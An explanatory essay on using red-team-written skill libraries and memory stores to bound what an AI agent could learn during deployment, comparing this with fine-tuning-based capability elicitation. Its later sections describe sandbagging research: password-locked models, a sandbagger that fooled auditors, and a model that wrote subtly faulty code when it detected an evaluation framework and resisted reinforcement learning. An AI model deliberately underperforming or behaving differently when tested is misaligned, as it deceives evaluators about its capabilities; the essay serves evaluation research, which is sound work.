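# Red-team-written skills and memories as a worst-case test of what an AI agent could learn by itself

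## What are curated starting states, and why would a safety evaluator build one?

A curated starting state is a collection of instructions, scripts and notes that experts write for an AI agent and install before a safety test begins. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a file or runs a command, sees the result, and picks the next action. Many agents also save what they work out during one task and read it again during later ones. So if an agent with nothing saved fails a test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the evaluator learns little about what the same agent could do after months of use.

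A curated starting state is an attempt to test in advance what an agent could learn over those months. A red team, a group of experts who try to bring out the worst a system can do, writes the best library it can for the dangerous task. The evaluator installs the library and runs the test. If the agent still fails, the evaluator would like to conclude that it could not have learned to do the task by itself either. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that checks this inference for a dangerous capability. The available evidence comes mostly from 2026 experiments on ordinary work, in which researchers gave agents skills and memories, or let them build their own, and counted the tasks they finished.

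### What saved experience changes

Saved experience affects test results more on some tasks than others. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island where they could build with blocks, writing to memory files as they went. The researchers then gave measurable goals to these experienced agents and to fresh agents, whose memory files held only a template. Asked to place objects on a landmark called the Spire, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the fresh agents 3.5. The two groups scored about the same at building a tall tower, though two experienced agents stopped at four blocks, lower than any fresh agent's tower.

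*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, comes closer to what safety evaluators worry about. It reran tasks that two Claude models had failed, after clearing the agent's working context of everything except the high-level lessons from the failed attempt. Success rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A second try without the lessons mostly repeated the first one's mistakes, so the gain came from the lessons. The gain is modest, but the lessons came from only one earlier attempt per task, and an agent in daily use makes many attempts.

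Several writers have concluded that a safety test goes out of date when the system keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how evaluations expire, focusing mainly on systems whose internal parameters change during use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists less informative pre-deployment tests as a likely drawback of such learning. The agents in the two experiments above changed in a simpler way, by having more to read.

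### What an agent keeps

The weights of the language model in these agents, the numbers that training produced, do not change while the agent works. Only the text that reaches the model changes. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, loads files, runs the model's actions and returns the results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that connects the model to its environment. The harness also assembles the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Saved experience makes a difference only when some of it reaches that window, or when the model runs a script it saved earlier.

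Everything an agent keeps between tasks outside its weights makes up its store. A store can hold:

- skills, which are reusable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task;
- lessons, short pieces of general advice drawn from earlier successes or failures;
- notes, which hold facts about a particular user, project or machine;
- records of what happened in earlier runs.

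*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* calls learning of this kind storage-based and distinguishes it from learning within a single session and learning that changes the weights. A curated starting state simulates only storage-based learning.

Commercial products already use stores routinely. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, begins each session with an empty context window, and Anthropic documents two ways of carrying knowledge over. People write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes notes for itself, a feature that is on by default in local sessions. An index of those notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, is loaded into the context at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the longer note files when it needs them. The notes mostly record everyday details such as the user's preferences and corrections, current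 deadlines, and where to find the issue tracker. The agent is designed to leave out debugging fixes and anything else it could work out again from the code. Skills and lessons are the more interesting part of a store for a safety evaluator, because they can contain techniques for carrying out tasks.

### How a skill and a lesson reach the model

The common format for skills comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. A skill is a folder. It must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and goes on to the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. A harmless skill, invented here as an illustration, might have this SKILL.md:

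```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Checks that the lines of a supplier invoice add up
  to its total. Use when the user asks to check or query an invoice.
---
1. Run scripts/read_invoice.py on the PDF. It prints one row per item.
2. Multiply quantity by unit price and compare with the printed amount.
3. Add up the rows. Take off any discount before adding tax.
4. If the invoice is not in pounds, read references/currencies.md.
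5. List every mismatch. Do not change the invoice.
```

Lessons are shorter. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave each one a title, a one-sentence description and some content. An expert could seed a store with a lesson in the same form:

```
Title: Look for a credit note before reporting an overcharge
Description: The supplier may already have refunded the difference.
Content: When a total looks too high, search the folder for a credit
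  note with the same invoice number and subtract it first.
```

Suppose a clerk at a British firm asks the agent to check the March invoice from a French supplier. At startup, the harness had already copied the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, according to the Agent Skills *Specification* (a token is a word or part of one). The five numbered steps stay on disk for now.

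The lesson enters the context first, without the model choosing it. ReasoningBank's software turns the clerk's request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored tasks with the closest numbers, and adds their lessons to the system prompt. The model then chooses the skill itself. It matches the request to the description of invoice-check and runs a command that reads SKILL.md, which puts the whole file in the context. Next it runs the script. The rows the script prints enter the context, but its code doesn't have to. The model also opens the currency file, but only because the supplier bills in euros. The total turns out to be 40 euros too high, and because of the lesson, the model looks for a credit note before it reports an overcharge.

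After each task, ReasoningBank uses a language model to classify the attempt as a success or failure without an answer key. It then extracts lessons from both successes and failures and adds them to the store. Ouyang and colleagues started with an empty store, whereas a red team would fill it before the first task.

A skill or lesson written by the red team can go unused because of how it is loaded. The model has to open a skill itself, and it may never open one whose description is vague. The harness puts seeded lessons in front of the model, but it finds a lesson only if the red team filed it under a task similar to the one in the test.

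### Where skill libraries come from

The idea of stored know-how is much older than language models. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human thinking that stored procedures separately from facts. Among agents built on language models, the usual starting point is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft. Its language model, GPT-4, proposed tasks for itself, wrote a small program for each and ran it in the game. When a program produced an error, GPT-4 received the message and tried again. Voyager added a program to its library only after a second instance of GPT-4 had judged the task complete, and for each new task it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions fitted best.

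Some systems of this kind stored things other than programs. Reflexion stored written reflections, and Agent Workflow Memory stored workflows. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) groups both with Voyager. In September 2025, ReasoningBank added lessons from failure.

Anthropic published its skill format on 16 October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Voyager had written its own library, but Anthropic's format was primarily a way for people to give their expertise to an agent. Anthropic also said it hoped agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The format spread fast, and Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections when they assembled their benchmark. A red team can therefore write skills in a form that agents already know how to use, and an agent's own skills can take the same form.

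### Inability arguments and elicitation

Curated starting states matter to evaluators because of inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that this must be true even without safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps. A red team lists the ways in which the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations. Systems must also keep failing them "even as they learn or are modified" during deployment. Clymer and colleagues suggested supporting that step by monitoring the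 system after release, forecasting its abilities, and leaving a margin of safety. Their example was a model that picks up the missing steps of a weapon design after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. An agent that keeps good notes on such conversations might do the same without any training, and a curated starting state lets evaluators test for this in advance.

A failed test supports an inability argument only if the evaluator really tried to get the model to pass. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists common techniques such as better prompts, access to tools like a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites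 research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its later post *More compute, more capability* adds that the measured result also depends on the cap on an agent's computing budget. Evaluators also have to account for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Installing an expert library looks like another elicitation technique, but unlike a good prompt, which brings out what the model can already do, a library may also give the model knowledge it never had.

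### Waiting for the store, or writing it

An evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do after months of use can let it work for months and then test it. The agent then has an accumulated state, a store of skills and memories built from its own work without expert help. After surveying 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar approach in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, with evidence gathered over a long sequence of changes to the agent's store instead of one-time measurements. They focus more on whether an agent stays safe as its store changes than on how capable it becomes, but the same reasoning applies to measuring capability.

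Waiting for an agent to build up its own skills does not always take long. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that kept a folder of its own skills completed more tasks than one that started fresh each time, on all three business platforms tested. On two of them, the folder grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. But these were routine office jobs in which the same few patterns recur. The agent also went through the tasks only once, in a fixed order, with a single model. The order affects both which skills the agent stores and how much it gains from them, since skills saved from early tasks can be used in later ones. Waiting for a dangerous capability raises a further problem, because the evaluator would have to let the agent practise it.

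Writing the store avoids much of this. Experts can produce one in days or weeks, and the evaluator pays for their time instead of months of agent runs. The store is a folder of files, so the evaluator can freeze it, copy it into a clean environment for every run, and try it on a new model the day that model appears. Li and colleagues work this way with ordinary skills. They run each task in a fresh container with and without the skills to isolate what the skills contribute, and they found gains in all 18 combinations of model and harness.

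In an early test of an installed store, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's finished library to AutoGPT, a different agent, and tested both agents on four new Minecraft tasks with three attempts at each. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. Voyager succeeded in eleven attempts without the library and all twelve with it, and the library mainly made it faster. The same library helped the two agents by quite different amounts even though they were built on the same model, so a low score with an installed library could reflect a poor match between library and agent.

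Expert-written stores may contain too much or too little. If experts write down things that the agent might never find out, the agent can pass a test it would never have passed alone, and the curated score then overestimates what it could learn by itself. Li and colleagues guard against the crudest case by requiring that a skill teach how to solve a class of problems and never give the solution to the one in the test. That rule still allows any amount of general expertise that the agent could not have acquired.

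A library can also leave the agent less capable than it could have become on its own. An agent that has spent months in one environment may know its quirks better than visiting experts do, and what helps a human specialist may be of little use to a model. Experience can also change how an agent works, as well as what it knows. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with a history of similar tasks stop checking whether what they learned still holds. Hand-written histories can hide this effect because they introduce their own procedures. The paper recommends that tests of memory in changing environments use the agent's own past runs or report which procedures the hand-written histories contain. A red team's library is hand-written by definition, and it may well give the agent too much help on some tasks and too little on others.

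## What exactly is the curated score supposed to bound?

Whether a library gives an agent too much or too little depends on what the evaluator wants the score to show. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post by Joshua Clymer for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. In Clymer's definition, a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, whereas an ordinary benchmark score only records how a model performed when it was tested.

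An evaluator gets to such a number in four steps. The first is to pick a measure of risk, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways into a program) a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a proxy task, brings out the model's best performance on it, and uses the results to estimate a bound on the original measure. A curated store helps only with the third step. However good the store is, the evaluator still has to argue, for example, that breaking into a practice network resembles breaking into a real one.

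Evaluators can't test every criminal who might use a model, or every condition the model might later be in, so they test a substitute, which Clymer calls a bounding adversary. The substitute must be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. In a test with a curated store, the substitute is the agent plus the store, so the evaluator has to say whom or what that combination replaces.

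### Misuse and self-teaching need different libraries

The score could be an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by modifying it or building software around it, or on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. Redwood Research calls estimating the first human-bounding elicitation and estimating the second generalization-bounding elicitation. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both. A curated store can serve either purpose, because a criminal can install a folder of skills as easily as a red team can, and because the notes an agent saves are among the inputs that affect what it does later.

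For misuse, the red team writes the library that an attacker might write. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Evaluators can judge whether the red team is a good enough substitute by comparing its labour and skills with the attackers'. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept this reasoning in principle but think that current evaluations very likely miss important routes to harm. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. They may also be less capable than a nation state.

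For self-teaching, the red team has to write what the agent could have written, given its tools, its tasks and the feedback it gets. An unpublished method for attacking a certain type of router belongs in the misuse library if attackers might know it, but in the self-teaching library only if the agent could work it out or come across it. The self-teaching library also needs material that an outside attacker might never think of, such as a note that one internal server drops connections after 90 seconds, or that the model tends to misread the output of a particular scanning tool.

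A score from a misuse library will often be too high as an estimate of what the agent could learn alone, and a score from a self-teaching library may be too low as an estimate of what the agent could do for a criminal who brings expert knowledge. A developer who wants to bound both has to run the test once with each library.

Self-teaching is the harder of the two to bound. Barnett and Thiergart point out that in a misuse test, evaluators can ignore any ability that no human could bring out. They can't do that for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that the evaluators never found. Barnett and Thiergart add that people should stop thinking of a system as having a fixed set of capabilities once it can acquire new ones by itself.

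### What has to stay fixed

Clymer's argument covers only stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment do not change. No red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" as it invents better methods over several years. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. The developer tests under somewhat worse conditions than the current ones and repeats the test as conditions change. This works only while the AI software stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still act on a bad result.

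An agent that keeps notes doesn't fit this condition, because its store changes after almost every task. The evaluator can let the store vary and instead fix the model, the harness and the accumulation budget, which covers the tasks, tokens, time, feedback and access the agent has for building its store. The claim then takes a form like "this model, in this harness, will score below 50% after up to six months of this kind of work". A new model, a new tool or a seventh month falls outside the claim and requires another test.

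*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, notes that results may depend heavily on a system's configuration, including its tools and memory. It calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment and the elicitation procedure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the agent with its memory intact and again with it reset, using the same model, tools and computing budget, and retesting the same capabilities after each update. Without these controls, an evaluator who sees a score rise from 20% to 30% can't tell whether the agent learned something or somebody gave it a better search tool.

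### The bound in symbols

No published work appears to state this bound formally, so the definitions below are new. The closest existing framework is in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the language model fixed, lets the agent rewrite its own prompts, code and tools, and measures each version by its expected reward. The definitions here keep the harness fixed too, so only the store changes.

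Let V(s) be the expected score on the dangerous-capability test when the agent starts with store s. We use the expected score because an agent with the same store can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. An evaluator estimates V(s) by averaging many runs, each starting from a fresh copy of s. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) used such copies to follow agents learning in a market simulation. It copied their memories or skills before learning began and after each of five learning episodes, and tested the copies on episodes the agents had not seen.

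Let S_B be the store the agent has built after using up budget B. S_B is random, since the same agent with the same budget would build a different store on another occasion. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from two memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, each run three times under identical conditions on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

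Some of that gap is luck in carrying out the tasks, which V(s) averages out. But Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to early chance events that compound and leave the agents with substantially different memories. Task order also mattered. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points with the tasks in their default order, which starts with easy ones, but lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled them. A budget therefore has to specify the order of the tasks, or at least how it may vary.

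Because S_B is random, V(S_B) is too, and the evaluator has to decide which of its possible values to guard against. The average would be a poor choice, because many agents would end up above it. A better target, T, is a high quantile, such as the value that V(S_B) stays at or below 95% of the time:

```
P( V(S_B) ≤ T ) = 0.95
```

Even 95% may be too low if many agents build separate stores. With 100 independent agents, the chance that at least one exceeds this T is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need to set T at roughly the 99.95th percentile.

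Research on rare model outputs has used comparable targets. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer across all the queries a model will receive in deployment. It treats this maximum as random because nobody knows which queries will arrive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that the worst of a given number of unseen queries will exceed a threshold.

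A more cautious evaluator could set T to the maximum of V(s) over every store that the agent could reach within its budget. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so it could in principle produce almost any text, including, with minuscule probability, the best hacking manual ever written. If every possible store counts as reachable, the maximum has little to do with what agents will actually build. Cai and colleagues define reachability as the probability that one run of the agent's self-modification process produces a change that meets a set standard. An evaluator could similarly ignore any score that the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching. The maximum then becomes a very high quantile, so the two versions of T differ mainly in how much risk they leave out.

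A larger budget does not always produce a better store. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents revised their skills for 30 rounds without feedback. One model's pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7%, and another's from 52.9% to 40.2%. More than half of each drop came in the first round. An evaluator who measures only the final store could therefore miss an earlier peak. If the claim covers the first six months, T should be a quantile of the highest value V reaches in that time.

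Let c be the curated store. Its score, V(c), is a valid bound if it is at least T. The difference V(c) − T is the overshoot if it is positive and the undershoot if it is negative.

### Three scores for the same agent

Imagine an agent that a developer tests on breaking into practice networks. The developer regards a score of 50% as dangerous. With an empty store, the agent scores 20%. Suppose that T is 40%, which a real evaluator would not know. Three red teams of differing skill might produce these results:

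| Curated score | Difference from T | What the evaluator concludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | +18 points | The agent could become dangerous by itself | False alarm |
| 47% | +7 points | The agent will stay below 50% | Usable bound |
| 35% | −5 points | The agent will not get above 35% | False reassurance |

The 58% score might lead the developer to delay the release or switch off the agent's memory over a level of danger the agent was very unlikely to reach alone. The score would then be a false alarm about self-teaching, but if criminals could write a library that good, it would be an accurate warning about misuse.

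The 47% score overstates what the agent could learn, but it is still useful. It lies above T and below the danger line, so the evaluator's conclusion is correct. With T at 40% and the danger line at 50%, a library gives a valid and useful bound only if it scores between the two. If T were 48%, that range would shrink from ten points to two.

The evaluator reports 35% as a ceiling, but the agent can exceed it. In this example the agent still stays below 50%, so the developer makes the right decision by luck, while believing that the safety margin is 15 points instead of 10. If T were 55%, the red team's library could still score 35%, and the developer, given the same test result, would release an agent that can teach itself to cross the danger line.

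### Why a low score needs a second argument

The usual rule for capability tests is that a success proves more than a failure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper limit, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. In one test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When another team put different software around it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that the most harmful behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that established methods cannot estimate the worst case with high confidence.

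A red team's library runs into the same problem. Write V* for the highest score that any store at all could give this agent. The red team tries various libraries and keeps the best one, so V(c) can't be higher than V*. The agent's own stores can't beat V* either, so T is also no higher than V*:

```
V(c) ≤ V*   and   T ≤ V*
```

We cannot tell from these two facts whether V(c) is above or below T. If the red team had found the best possible store, V(c) would equal V* and the bound would certainly hold. More searching may bring the team closer to V*, but the team cannot tell how far away it still is.

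A low curated score therefore supports an inability argument only if the evaluator has a separate reason to think that c is at least as good as anything the agent would build. In the misuse case, people write the libraries on both sides, so the evaluator can compare their labour and expertise. The comparison is weaker for self-teaching, since the agent may come to know its environment better than the experts do. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about training on human demonstrations, because humans may struggle to guess the best strategy for a model.

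Even if c contained everything the agent could ever write, plus the experts' own material, it could score lower than a library the agent wrote itself, because extra text sometimes hurts. In the shuffled runs by Ye and colleagues, agents with memories did worse than agents with none. The researchers suggest that one reason is that the agents saved plausible advice that did not apply, such as recommendations to use a programming interface when they could only use a browser. Similarly, an agent could miss a useful lesson in an expert's library because it first loads and follows other material that does not work.

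The evaluator could also check the red team's record on harmless tasks, where it is safe to let the agent build its own stores and see whether they beat the team's libraries. A good record would be evidence, although it would come from tasks other than the dangerous one.

A high curated score is easier to investigate than a low one. It shows that the agent can do the task with that library, but not whether the agent could have written the library itself. To investigate this, the evaluator can remove whatever the agent had no way of finding out and run the test again. If the score drops from 58% to 45%, much of the concern came from the removed material. After a low score, the evaluator instead has to work out what the red team failed to write.

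## How far does the analogy with fine-tuning hold?

When evaluators suspect that a low score understates what a model can do, they often fine-tune it, which means changing its weights through extra training on a small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model still fails after this training, that is stronger evidence that it can't do the task than a failure when it was only prompted.

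Installing an expert library resembles fine-tuning, but with text in place of training. Fine-tuning has two uses in these tests. It can make a model show abilities it is holding back, and it can simulate an attack, because anyone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A library can simulate what an agent might write for itself, but it is much less effective at making a model show abilities it is holding back.

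### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

To find out whether fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For coding, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give good answers to prompts with the password and to copy the answers of a much weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, to prompts without it. An evaluator who doesn't know the password gets poor code from the model. The model's score with the password measures how much ability there is to find.

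On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too, even when each kind had its own password.

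The demonstrations did have to be good. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task but somebody can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in criticising code. It recovered less in maths, because the locked model was copying a model so bad at maths that training had few correct attempts to reward. When the model had been locked into producing random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

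The password was a simple rule that the researchers had added late in training. In a toy experiment, models that learned the rule from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used another method, circuit breaking, to make the ability harder to reach. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

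On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Hofstätter and colleagues recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model with prompting, for example by showing solved questions or writing the first words of the model's answer. On programming problems, prompting failed against the circuit-broken models. Only fine-tuning worked, either on good solutions or on examples that taught the model not to refuse. The programming result matters more for a red team, because a library reaches the model mainly as part of its prompt, and breaking into a network is closer to programming than to picking an answer from a list. Newer methods also have limits. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal signals. It did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models but recovered nothing from circuit-broken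 ones.

### Models that hold back on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find those two. One of the two, Cedar, imitated a weaker model so well that the blue team named it as the only model fit to deploy.

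The blue team's prompting included solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them odd, such as Bible verses. Many of these prompts raised honest models' scores at least as much as sandbagging models' scores. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task, repeated many times, restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The demonstration had to match the tested task, since training Oak, the sandbagger that held back only on a hacking exercise, on different tasks did not raise its hacking score. Training against refusals helped neither model, although it had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues.

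Models can resist reinforcement learning more easily than supervised fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw a line that loads a testing framework used by safety evaluators. Its code passed about 65% of the test cases normally and about 20% when that line was present. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower score, because the model never tried the good solutions that training would have rewarded. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model restored its full performance in about 100 steps.

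How much training helps also depends on how the model holds back. Jang and colleagues trained one model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and another to always pick the shortest answer. Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50%. The second didn't improve at all, even though it followed its rule in only 80% of cases, compared with 95% for the first.

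*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined the two kinds of training. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then brought out the rest of the model's ability. This worked only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment; otherwise, it performed well in training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* points out that the study used short, single-step tasks, and that long agent tasks offer many more chances to go subtly wrong.

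Researchers trained all of these models to sandbag, and a model that started sandbagging by itself might be harder to train to perform at its full ability. Even so, fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the task worked best across the experiments.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

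Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house datasets, including a synthetic one for the skill where it trailed human experts most. For cybersecurity, they trained it at a command line on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string.

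OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and scored lower on the other three. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. OpenAI reasoned that if gpt-oss at its most dangerous is less capable than o3, and o3 is below the "High" level, then gpt-oss is below it too.

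Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful runs, and changed the software around it so that the model proposed several next steps and chose among them. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Worked examples and better software both did little, which suggests that written libraries might too. But Wallace and colleagues didn't test a library of skills, and they list their simple scaffolds among the reasons they might have fallen short of the model's maximum. Most of the failures they saw came from poor general habits, such as misjudging time limits, wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too early. An agent's store could well contain lessons about these mistakes. However, a library is in effect a large collection of hints, and gpt-oss often didn't take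 full advantage of the hints it got in the larger practice networks, where every model scored zero without them.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted nine. METR was still concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI also had not examined what a richer attacker could do, or what might follow if a biology start-up retrained the model heavily and released the result. The ceiling therefore applies to one kind of attacker with one budget, much as a curated score applies to one accumulation budget.

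Fine-tuning has since become part of the standard advice on open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. Jang and colleagues modelled one of their experiments on OpenAI's biology training and produced a model that resisted the training. When shown a tag marking a safety evaluation, the model got worse at the questions during training, even though correct answers were rewarded. A developer who relied on reinforcement learning alone could mistake such a result for the limit of the model's ability.

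### What a library cannot do to a model

Clymer's post for Redwood Research lists three conditions that must hold before an evaluator can trust fine-tuning to remove sandbagging. First, a model that would hold back in the test must also hold back during training, since training can't correct behaviour that never appears. Second, the training signal must score underperformance lower than full effort. Third, training must actually remove the behaviour it penalises.

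A library supplies no such signal. If the agent reads a skill and then does the task badly on purpose, its weights stay the same, and it starts the next run just as inclined to fail. The red team does learn from the low score, and it can rewrite the skill and try again. This improves the text, but it changes the model's willingness only if the team happens on wording that persuades the model to try. The blue team's experience with Cedar suggests that this is hard to do and hard to recognise.

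Fine-tuning, too, can fail to penalize underperformance if human experts demonstrate a worse method than the model's own. Redwood Research gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate those experts might do worse. Experts who write skills can also prescribe a worse method, but a skill, unlike a demonstration, can state a goal without fixing every step.

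A model can defeat reinforcement learning by never trying a good approach. Redwood Research suggests that a human could counter this by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does so. A written skill can give those instructions, which is an advantage over rewards. If the skill lists ten steps, the evaluator can read the record of the run and see where the agent stopped following them. This might expose crude sandbagging, but it would be less useful against a model like the one Jang and colleagues trained, which wrote code that ran without errors and gave plausible reasons for it.

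The library clearly fails the requirement that training remove the underperformance, because a model can ignore text in its context window. In their MMLU experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues included a question with its correct answer in every prompt and trained the locked model to answer badly anyway. An agent could ignore an entire library in the same way. Refusal causes the same problem more openly, since a model that refuses to attack a network will usually still refuse after reading instructions for the attack.

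The library might even prompt the model to sandbag. A polished set of expert files on breaking into networks could suggest to the model that it is being tested, which would be a problem if training works only when the model can't distinguish it from deployment. A store the agent had built over months of work would look different. Red teams could imitate the style of an agent's own notes, but no experiment in this literature shows whether that would help.

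### What a library can do that training cannot

Although a library does little to make a model perform tasks it refuses, it matches the threat that the evaluator wants to measure. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss because attackers could fine-tune it. An agent that keeps notes adds text, so adding text most closely imitates what it will do. The experts' skills also take the same form as the agent's own, so the same loading problems would hamper both.

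Fine-tuning may also miss the relevant ability entirely. Redwood Research describes a model that learns during a long task by updating its internal state. If that ability arose as a by-product of training on shorter tasks, developers might be unable to train the model to display it, and the model could easily conceal it. Similarly, an agent's skill at using hundreds of saved notes might not show up in training on separate short problems. A test with a large library gives the agent those notes to use, but the agent never has to decide what is worth writing down.

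A skill can also store a long, detailed procedure more reliably than training on a few demonstrations can. It can hold fifty steps, with scripts and exact commands, and the agent can look up each step when it gets there.

People can also read a library. After fine-tuning, an evaluator knows what was in the training data but not what the model learned from it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* makes a related criticism, that fine-tuning reveals little about where in the model an ability was blocked. With a library, the evaluator can remove items one at a time to test their effects, and experts who disagree about whether the agent could have written a particular note can at least read it.

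### Eliciting and teaching

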